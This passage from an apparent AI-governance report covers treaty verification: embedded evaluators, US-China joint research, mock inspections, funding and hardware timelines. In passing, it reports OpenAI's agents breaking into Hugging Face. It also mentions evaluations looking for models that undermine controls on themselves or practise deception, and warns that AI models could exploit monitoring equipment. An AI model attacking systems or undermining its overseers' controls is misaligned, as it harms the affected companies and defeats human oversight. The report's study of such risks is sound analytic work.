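### Outsiders inside the companies

Several institutions already give outsiders some view of frontier AI development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe arrangements that began this autumn. The AI Act gives the European Commission its powers, which The Next Web described in August. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous capabilities.

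| Who checks | What they can see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit, at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Publish conclusions that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require redactions |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Publish reports, which OpenAI can redact and ask to delay |
| European Commission | General-purpose models, which it can evaluate by law | Restrict sales in Europe, or fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover |
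| UK AISI | Models that companies share with it | Report on what the models can do |

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Amodei has called this kind of access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

METR's experience also shows how hard it is to publish evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers who trust METR lose little from the redactions, but Beijing has no particular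 reason to trust METR, and Chinese companies are among the developers that could use the redacted information.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, even for domestic purposes, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. These are fair objections to relying on METR alone, but weaker objections to the experiment, which is teaching both sides what an insider can find out.

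OpenAI's assessors have less access. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, and any inspector should want the same right.

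It matters whether evaluators work inside the AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody testing a finished model could have foreseen July's break-in at Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

The White House Accord may spread such arrangements. Anthropic describes its pledge as partnering with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. It is less clear how much those auditors will see. OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting the Accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that plausible, though the pilot falls short of what Altman had promised. If the pilot does meet the Accord, companies can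 comply while giving auditors much narrower access than METR's at Anthropic.

### From checking a company to checking a rival

All of these outsiders have an easier job than a treaty inspector would. Anthropic chose METR, can end the arrangement and may gain a better reputation from it. A government would be admitting inspectors its rival had chosen, and if it wanted to cheat, it could use its police and courts to keep staff quiet.

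METR and Apollo also do different work from treaty inspectors. They study whether models and safeguards are safe, and do not count chips, search for undeclared data centres or check that a power meter is genuine, so a year of embedded assessments would train few people in these tasks. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers, which cover both Chinese and American developers, but only for models on the European market. A state could comply in full and still train a secret model that it never sold in Europe.

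Even two companies under the same law find it hard to check each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not, even though the tests would have exposed far less than a treaty inspection.

A mutual deal also needs a capable agency in each country, partly to host the other's inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI. China does have a self-described counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says its main role is to represent China abroad. The two governments could start by building this capacity separately. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety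 for the United States and China*, calls a similarly modest approach "AI safety in parallel". Working separately would produce officials who know the subject, but neither country would learn whether the other's inspectors could catch it cheating.

### Research that both governments can trust

The most direct attempt to plan joint work is the paper by Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western authors, which the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026. They begin by asking how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "Our developers are responsible" is not one. "No developer here has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP without declaring it" is. They then discuss three complementary approaches. Going by the names, the tools covered so far would divide roughly as follows:

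- **Oversight-based verification** relies on people, such as embedded auditors, inspectors and interviewers.
- **Proof-based verification** relies on mathematics, such as cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.
- **Infrastructure-based verification** relies on equipment, such as attesting chips, network taps and power meters.

Auditors, proofs and monitoring equipment have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A loyal team can deceive an auditor. It cannot fake a sound proof, but the proof shows only that a declared calculation was correct and doesn't cover calculations elsewhere. Equipment can monitor a whole building, but only if both governments trust it.

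Trust in the equipment depends on who developed it, and Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research whose results both would trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification suitable for such cooperation but warn that one side could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool. The safest arrangement may be to share designs and test results while each country makes its own devices. Baker and colleagues borrow another safeguard from the IAEA, in which the owner of a data centre can examine a random sample of the Verifier's devices for functions they should not have.

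Some Chinese experts want the same kinds of tools. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for third-party tests, tamper-evident records of what models do and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights. The article is about the safety of released models and does not call for a limit on training, but the engineering overlaps a good deal with what verifying such a limit would require.

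The two governments could raise the subject in their AI dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) reports that they agreed in Washington to create the dialogue as well as the incident channel, with the next round due in November. IFP wants the dialogue to prepare verification measures. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, which would also review incidents afterwards. If the technical subgroup were already meeting to investigate data-centre incidents, it could also take on equipment tests without a new treaty.

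Such bodies are fragile. In ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, a veteran US diplomat recalls that China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and adds that channels can formally exist but go unused.

A group of scientists might keep working through a crisis, as the seismologists in Geneva did in the 1980s. Krawec's proposal for a global verification research initiative would create something close to an AI version of that group. It would work on measuring compute, auditing models and common reporting standards, perhaps within the OECD's AI partnership. China is not an OECD member, so a UN body would probably suit a US-China programme better. Like the seismologists, an AI group would need a standing mandate and repeated trials.

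### A first joint experiment

Governments can start practising inspections at home before any of this. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the head of Amodo (writing as tomsmilton), proposes that AISI set up a verification team and hold mock inspections in British data centres, as Britain once did at its own defence sites. AISI's experts would try to disguise training as inference while others tried to catch them. Experiments with other governments would follow in 2027. Amodo would benefit from such a programme. Still, the first steps need no foreign government's consent and could use computers Britain already has.

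A first US-China experiment could use the same exercise. It would be easiest in a third country, with a few servers and a publicly available model, so that neither side had secrets on site. The host team would run 60 sessions of inference and hide some training in 30 of them, chosen at random. The visiting team would have a power meter, network taps, the host's records and an hour to question the host's staff. After each session, it would say whether it had found training. The teams would then swap roles.

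The experiment should measure three things. One is q, the chance of catching a cheat, which had to reach 50% in the earlier worked example. If the visitors caught 24 of the 30 disguised sessions, the true rate would probably lie between 61% and 92%, above the required 50%. Catching 8 out of 10 would leave a range from 44% to 97%, so a short demonstration would not establish whether q is high enough.

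Another is the rate of false accusations. Even if thirty honest sessions produced no false accusations, the true rate could still be almost 10%, which is far too high for inspectors who make checks every day.

The last is how much the visitors learn that they shouldn't, which determines k, the harm from access. The host could plant harmless secrets on the servers, such as an unusual training setting or a fictitious customer's name, and afterwards ask the visitors to write down everything they noticed. Both governments would then have a first measurement of how much inspectors learn from a visit, taken at a site where leaks would do neither of them any harm.

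## Who is doing the work and who pays for it

A joint experiment would need engineers to build the monitoring equipment and others to attack it, and very few people do either. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimated in August 2026 that fewer than a dozen projects worldwide were developing technical verification for international coordination, with about 15 full-time engineers between them. He also estimated that fewer than three of the projects had more than five full-time staff, and that total spending to date was under £15 million, possibly as little as £5 million.

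Milton has an interest in these figures, because a tiny field makes the £10 million project he wants from the British government look like a world leader. IFP writes that "barely 50 people" work on technical verification, and calls even that optimistic. Tim Fist, who directs IFP's work on emerging technology, said in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that he had probably dealt with nearly everyone on the engineering side, and that there were "definitely less than 50". His estimate isn't separate from IFP's, and IFP thanks Milton for his comments, so nobody seems to have made a fully independent count. Milton's figure of 15 is compatible with IFP's 50, since he counts only full-time engineers. The AViD workshop in May drew more than 100 people, but many of them presumably spend most of their time on something else.

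A treaty would need far more people. Fist says inspectors would have to make about 10,000 visits a year to be 90% confident that the world's 20 million AI chips were where they should be. The IAEA makes about 3,000 inspections a year.

### Where the money has come from

Philanthropists have provided most of the known money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which both support work on AI safety, gave FlexHEG projects about $4 million in November 2024. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, engineers demonstrated an early prototype that month, but by early 2026 no FlexHEG project was active. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, has also supported FlexHEG, though Anestrand gives no sum.

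Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited researchers to apply for $2 million to $10 million in total. Longview, which advises donors, has since closed the call. If it awarded what it expected to, its grants and the FlexHEG money come to $6 million to $14 million, or roughly £4.5 million to £10.5 million. That fits Milton's range, although some of Longview's money may have gone to location checks for export controls, which Milton might not count. A government also funds the red team that attacks verification tools at Lucid's testbed.

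These sums are small even by the standards of AI safety. The AI Security Institute has gathered £27 million for its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, and £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI. In 1959, Berkner's panel recommended spending $18 million a year on seismology, or about $200 million in today's money. That annual sum is about ten times Milton's total estimate.

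### What Washington has done since the letter

In a statement on the July letter, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says it hopes to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". At least one laboratory therefore seems to expect the government to act first.

The US government has been active on AI since then, but its main announcements address other problems. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the September launch. The government may learn more about American developers through the safety teams and auditors that companies promised under the accord, but it will learn nothing about Chinese developers this way.

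A task force that began work in October could go further by proposing a verification programme. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. It would be a natural place for the proposal because Clayton also oversees the agencies that IFP wants to search for foreign data centres.

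The most obvious body to run such a programme is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. It would struggle to take on verification as well at its present size, which Fist puts at about 30 staff and a budget of about $15 million. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year.

### Why so few people want to pay

Verification would benefit every country that a dangerous AI system could harm, including those that paid nothing. Suppose a £100 million programme would bring the world £1 billion in expected benefits, divided in proportion to the size of each economy. Britain, with about 3% of world output, would gain £30 million, so it would do better to let someone else pay. The United States, with about a quarter, would gain £250 million and should be willing to fund the programme alone.

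Free-riding therefore explains the caution of small countries better than that of the United States or China. Those two may doubt that the benefits are so large, or may not want a deal at all. So Milton's pitch to British ministers focuses on benefits that Britain could keep for itself, such as a new industry and a seat at the negotiations.

Private investors have a different problem: nobody will buy treaty equipment until there is a treaty. The market could be large, because a deal might require a device in every big AI data centre in the world. But an investor who thought a deal had a 10% chance would need it to return ten times the stake just to break even on average. Two suspicious governments might also prefer to build their own devices from a published design, leaving the inventor with nothing to sell.

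Research is also expensive. IFP says one modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, which few university laboratories can afford.

Chip makers have the hardware and the engineers, but the features would cost them money without bringing in revenue. Fist says they have to finalize a design about a year before production starts, so an extra security feature competes with improvements customers want. Some foreign buyers might also avoid chips that can be used to monitor them. The Chip Security Act would address this by requiring some kind of security mechanism on exported chips. Fist prefers to offer a reward, which he calls conditional export controls. The US would allow a chip with location checks to be exported to more countries than an otherwise identical chip without them, so chip makers would have a financial reason to pay for the checks.

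The AI laboratories have very large budgets and seem better placed to pay, but so far Fist has seen only statements of concern from them and no commitments. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic set up a data centre together and practise proving claims to each other. This would be a bigger step than the mutual tests they failed to agree on this year.

The AI laboratories can be generous when a government takes the lead. In October Britain announced £600 million for biosecurity, cyber defence and AI research, according to Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The full £200 million would be at least 13 times what the world has spent on technical verification,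 by Milton's estimate, so a lack of money is probably not what keeps the AI laboratories from doing more on verification.

### Whether ordinary customers could fill the gap

Verification tools also have commercial uses. Longview notes that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models whose weights are files a thief could copy, and that AI laboratories are hiring hardware security staff. Ammann and Dalrymple add that a data centre could prove to customers that nobody had altered their work. Milton thinks users would like proof they are getting the model they paid for.

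Each of these products protects the buyer from somebody, but it is rarely the party that a treaty needs to check.

| Product | Whom the buyer distrusts | What a treaty could reuse | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for model weights | Thieves and spies | Tamper-detecting enclosures, limits on outgoing data | Evidence that holds up when the weights' owner is the suspect |
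| Confidential cloud services | The cloud company | Signed reports from the chip | Protection against a state that can take chips apart |
| Proof of which model is running | The company selling access | Methods for rerunning samples | Checks on training and on models that a company uses only in-house |

Confidential cloud services come closest to what verification needs, because the customer distrusts whoever controls the building, as a Verifier would. But a bank that wants to keep its data from a cloud company does not need a chip that can resist attack by a national laboratory, and will not pay for one.

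Protecting weights can conflict with verification. IFP warns that some monitoring equipment would give spies, disloyal staff or the AI models themselves another way to attack a data centre. It therefore recommends building separate sites, one for maximum security and one for maximum verifiability. It quotes a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small version of the secure site and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale one. A company that could afford only one site would presumably choose the secure one.

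Anestrand objects that chip makers would already have invested more in tamper-proofing if customers badly wanted it. That is why the earlier estimate for such hardware without a governance initiative was only 15%. Anestrand expects that even if the hardware reached the market, only a few data centres would use it, mostly for their most sensitive work.

There are a few signs of demand. The start-up Tamper Sec is developing physical protection that owners could add to existing servers, and another, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself if someone tampers with it. A serious theft of model weights could make such products much more popular. Customers might then pay for good enclosures and better signed reports, and treaty engineers could build on both. But customers are unlikely to pay for combining these parts into a system that stays secure even when the data centre's owner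 tries to defeat it, or for hiring people with the skills of a hostile intelligence service to test it by attacking it.

That leaves governments and philanthropists to fund the work. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* makes the same case for AI safety research in general, arguing that commercial incentives are often weaker when the benefits are widespread or far off.

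### What to fund first

The main proposals differ in how many approaches they would try at once. Milton's proposed team at AISI could first review existing pilots without funding anyone outside government, then give grants to new groups. Ammann and Dalrymple would concentrate on one flexible, open device. Longview favoured mechanisms that could be ready in one to five years, especially those that work on existing chips.

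IFP proposes the broadest programme. A consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry would run shared test equipment, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre. DARPA (the successor to the agency that funded Vela) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would run research programmes. The NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a scheme that could pay for some of this, so Congress would not need to approve new money for that part.

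This table compares the proposals. The results in the last column are suggestions for when to move on to something more expensive.

| What to fund | Known cost | Result that would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of today's chips and seals | No separate figure, though Longview's $2 million to $10 million could cover some | Skilled attackers fail for several months, or find flaws that engineers can fix |
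| A first British project | £10 million | The team catches most hidden training in mock inspections, with few false alarms |
| An open design for a FlexHEG device | About $30 million over three years | An outside laboratory builds a working copy and can account for every part |
| Shared test equipment | Over $3 million for one rack, tens of millions for an ideal cluster | Several groups' tools work together on modern hardware |
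| A verifiable data centre | No figure; RAND's small secure site would cost $37 million to $50 million | It runs frontier models at a cost that companies would accept |

Red-teaming should probably come first because it is cheap and can prevent wasted spending later. If a £1 million test has an even chance of exposing a fatal flaw in a device that would cost £30 million to develop, testing first saves £14 million on average. Red teams can also start before new devices exist. Longview wanted them to look for weaknesses in current chips that no software update could repair, and Nvidia might still be able to fix such a flaw in later Feynman chips if somebody found it soon.

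The best attackers work for governments, which is a good reason to set up a government team at the same time. Milton thinks serious red-teaming needs people with experience of state-level hacking, such as those at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But an agency that finds a way into the world's most popular AI chip might prefer to keep it secret and use it, so any agreement with such a team should settle beforehand what the team must disclose, as Lucid's does.

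Prizes are another way to find attackers, and the funder pays only for success. IFP points to ZPrize, an industry-funded competition that paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speeds rose between 2.3 and 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category. IFP also proposes a larger contest in which each team runs a small cluster under a mock treaty. Teams would win money for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP accepts that no contest could match what a real intelligence service would do.

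Even if a device survives such attacks, a rival still has to trust it. IFP concedes that American leadership could make other governments more suspicious of the results, but thinks speed matters more than international support at this stage. Publishing the designs would recover some of that trust at little extra cost, and a funder could require it for every grant.

The last four rows of the table add up to about $123 million, or some £90 million, if "tens of millions" means $30 million and the top of RAND's range is a rough guide to the cost of the verifiable data centre. That is less than a third of the £300 million in the earlier break-even calculation. Finding the staff may be harder than finding the money. If funders spent the £90 million over three years and half went on equipment, the rest would pay for about 75 engineers at £200,000 each a year, five times as many as Milton thinks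 there are now. Many thousands of people already test whether chips resist tampering and try to extract their secret keys, according to Fist, though most of them have probably never been offered work on a treaty.

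## Whether the tools can be ready before transformative AI

More money and engineers will achieve little if the tools arrive after the AI systems that governments wanted to limit. Judging whether they will arrive in time requires a forecast for the tools and another for AI, but people often quote dates for different things. A prototype may work in a laboratory years before a device survives serious attacks, and installing such devices in most large data centres may take years more. Forecasts of AI likewise refer to anything from an assistant that helps researchers to a system that outperforms experts at almost everything.

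### Forecasts for the tools

Later forecasters build on estimates in *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report found that leading AI chips already had many of the features needed to check how people use the chips. The main gap was protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The report estimated that leading chip firms could close this gap with 18 months to four years of work.

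*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, Anestrand's forecast from early 2026, uses a longer estimate from the same report, of four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips. That figure presumably refers to a stricter standard, under which even a hostile state with its own laboratory could not break in.

CNAS's January 2024 estimate of eighteen months assumed that leading firms would do the work. The hardware had not appeared by July 2025, but this is little evidence against the estimate, because those firms have not led the work. Advocates of FlexHEG, the second processor that monitors the AI chip, once thought that a concentrated effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. They received about $4 million, and the work produced one early demonstration.

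Anestrand updates the numbers like this:

- **Tamper-proof chips.** Progress since 2024 might save a year, which leaves three to seven years of development. Replacing the chips in major data centres takes another three to five. The total is 6 to 12 years from early 2026, so wide deployment becomes feasible around 2032 to 2037.
- **Retrofitted tamper-evident hardware.** Engineers would add it to existing servers, and inspectors would visit occasionally to look for signs of interference. This takes three to eight years in total, or until around 2029 to 2033.

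Both ranges assume plenty of money and full cooperation from chip makers, neither of which Anestrand expects immediately. If chip companies waited for governments to write the rules first, the ranges would shift a year later, to 2030–2034 for retrofits and 2033–2038 for tamper-proof chips. Almost a year has already passed without a large programme. Anestrand also stresses that these dates are when the tools could be ready, not when they probably will be.

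Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. In July 2025 they wrote that a few years of intense work could probably make rules about data-centre computations verifiable at scale. Their plan relies partly on separate checking hardware, so it depends less on new generations of AI chips. They deliberately assume the technical problem will be hard, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres. But they also assume major investment, which nobody has made yet.

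| Forecast | What would be ready | When | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Chips secure enough for hostile settings | After 18 months to four years of work | Leading chip firms do the work |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | One version of FlexHEG, designed and tested | In under two years | Engineers then have to retrofit it |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Checks on data-centre computations, at scale | Within a few years | Serious effort and major investment |
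| Anestrand, early 2026 | Retrofitted tamper-evident hardware, widely deployed | 2029 to 2033 | Money, chip-maker cooperation and site visits |
| Anestrand, early 2026 | Tamper-proof chips in major data centres | 2032 to 2037 | Money, chip-maker cooperation and replacement of old chips |

Only some of these dates are for deployment. A small team might build a demonstration network tap in a few months, as its designers estimate, but testing and deployment would take longer. Suppose a retrofit device takes six months to prototype and another 18 months to attack, redesign and attack again. Anestrand cites an estimate of two to four years to deploy retrofitted FlexHEG parts if integration goes smoothly. Work that began in January 2027 would then produce a working prototype in mid-2027 and finish between January 2031 and January 2033, at least three and a half years after the prototype.

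Some of the money and cooperation could come from governments that want the hardware for other reasons. Anestrand gives three estimates:

- a 50% chance that the United States requires location checks on exported chips before 2028
- a 35% chance that the few allied countries that control the chip supply chain coordinate on tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware by 2030
- a 25% chance that the European Union requires some kind of hardware mechanism before 2029

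The first is the most likely but would contribute the least, because firmware is enough for location checks. That estimate was also made before the Chip Security Act advanced this autumn.

### Forecasts for AI

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" on schedule and is making strong progress towards its public deadline of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses stricter milestones, defined by what an AI company would give up to keep its AI systems.

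| Milestone | Meaning | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Reached by September 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Advances AI research under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | A company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 or mid-2030, in two forecasts from April 2026 |
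| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would sooner have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, in a forecast from November 2026 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, in the same forecast |

None of these is transformative AI, which is defined by how much AI changes the world. The last comes closest, although factories, laws and customers could delay its effects by years. Verification probably has to be ready before transformative AI arrives. Once AI can do AI research without people, better models could follow quickly, so a limit on training would have to be in force by then.

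OpenAI's own measurements show uneven progress. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. They now complete only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so they evidently still need a good deal of direction.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times this year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly in August, when Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than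 three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

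The evidence for this is weaker than the change in the forecast suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The forecast date also varies by method. Extrapolating from staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028, while the group's full model, adjusted to match only METR's current estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

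Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. One objection is that faster AI research is weak evidence of how soon AI will master other fields, where good data may be hard to collect. Another is that Anthropic has probably given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress could be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

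Tadepalli also distrusts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team to keep frontier models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 is already capable, so the survey leaves out whatever help researchers were getting from AI a year ago.

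Others are in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that self-improving AI will lead to a sudden take-off at all.

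Past forecasts of AI progress have been both too slow and too fast. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the prediction much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes off that year, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A planner should therefore allow for transformative AI arriving next year or taking another decade.

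### Putting the two together

A rough calculation shows how much an early start could matter. Suppose AI "arrives" when it becomes too late to limit training, with a 30% chance of this happening in 2028, 40% in 2031 and 30% in 2036. The other columns give the chance that each kind of hardware is widely deployed by each date, depending on whether a well-funded programme starts now or in two years. All the numbers are illustrative.

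| AI arrives | Chance | Retrofit, start now | Retrofit, start in two years | Tamper-proof, start now | Tamper-proof, start in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2031 | 40% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 2036 | 30% | 95% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| **Overall** | | **55.5%** | **39%** | **25%** | **15%** |

The overall figure for a retrofit programme that starts now is

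0.30 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.555

Starting now instead of in two years raises the chance that retrofits will be ready before transformative AI by 16.5 percentage points. Twelve of those points come from the case in which transformative AI arrives in 2031. Starting early matters less for retrofits if it arrives in 2028, when even an early programme will probably be late, or in 2036, when a late one will probably still be ready in time. For tamper-proof chips, an early start adds 10 points, six of which come from the 2036 case.

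An early start on retrofits helps about as much if transformative AI comes soon as if it comes late. Someone close to the AI Futures Project's view might give the three dates probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. The chance that retrofits are ready in time is then 35% with an early start and 21% with a late one, a gain of 14 points. For a sceptic who gives the dates 10%, 30% and 60%, the chances are 76% and 63%, a gain of 13 points. People who disagree sharply about when transformative AI will arrive could therefore agree on when to start work on retrofits. Timelines matter more for tamper-proof chips, where an early start adds 15 points for the sceptic but only 5.5 for the person who expects transformative AI soon.

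Doubts about money and cooperation make a bigger difference. If chip makers are only 50% likely to cooperate, and the programme fails without them, every overall figure halves and starting retrofits early adds about 8 percentage points. The 10% chance for 2028 is also generous, since Anestrand thinks wide deployment won't be feasible before 2029.

The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a programme would raise the chance of usable tools by 30 percentage points. If the choice is between starting now and starting in two years, 16.5 points is a better figure, and the value a deal must have for the programme to break even rises from £20 billion to about £36 billion. The tools could also be needed sooner than the table implies, because a political opportunity for a deal might arise and pass well before transformative AI arrives.

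### Help from AI itself

If AI speeds up research, it should also speed up research on verification, a point pessimists may be overlooking. AI could write and check firmware, search designs for flaws and simulate attacks. Anestrand lists AI-assisted engineering among the reasons the hardware might arrive early.

AI would help most with development. Suppose it cut the time needed to develop a tamper-proof chip from between three and seven years to one. Replacing the chips in major data centres would still take three to five years, so the total would fall from 6–12 years to 4–6. A programme started in January 2027 would then finish between 2031 and 2033. Even if development took no time, the programme couldn't finish before 2030.

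Manufacturing can't speed up the way software development can. Changing a chip's silicon takes more than two years from design to shipping, and AI would shorten only part of that. Governments could reserve more of each year's chip production for replacements, but companies waiting for new chips would object.

Current AI agents are also weak at some of the work. A system that reruns a developer's declared computations is mostly inference code, and OpenAI's agents fail at three-quarters of complex tasks of that kind. If AI gets much better at this only shortly before transformative AI arrives, the help will come too late to matter much. Steady improvement until 2031 or later would be more useful.

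Chinese and American engineers would also have good reason to be suspicious of a security circuit designed by the other country's AI model. Both sides would want to inspect the design, take apart samples and test the device together. AI could help each side with its own inspection, but joint tests would still take time to arrange.

AI will help attackers as well. Scher and Thiergart list new threats from highly capable AI among the core difficulties of verification. A device installed in 2030 would have to withstand attackers in 2033, who would have much better AI than its designers did. If human experts would need five years to find a way past it, and AI let them work twice as fast, the device would last two and a half years, possibly less time than it took to install. Defenders can use AI to look for flaws before shipping and can fix firmware afterwards, but they can't easily fix a weak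 enclosure that is already on a million servers.

### Starting with cruder tools

Governments also don't have to wait for the best hardware. CNAS recommended a staged rollout, and Anestrand adopts the same order:

1. Firmware updates come first and could be ready in months, but their security would be weak.
2. Tamper-evident hardware comes next, together with occasional inspections.
3. Tamper-proof chips come last and reduce the need for visits.

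At each stage, governments could begin with the largest data centres and work down to smaller ones.

The early stages need the most access. Two rivals that had only just started to cooperate would have to admit each other's inspectors often, though they might need to do so less once the tamper-proof chips arrived years later. The harm from access, k in the earlier worked example, would be highest at the beginning. Staging therefore solves much of the engineering problem but makes the first agreement harder to reach.

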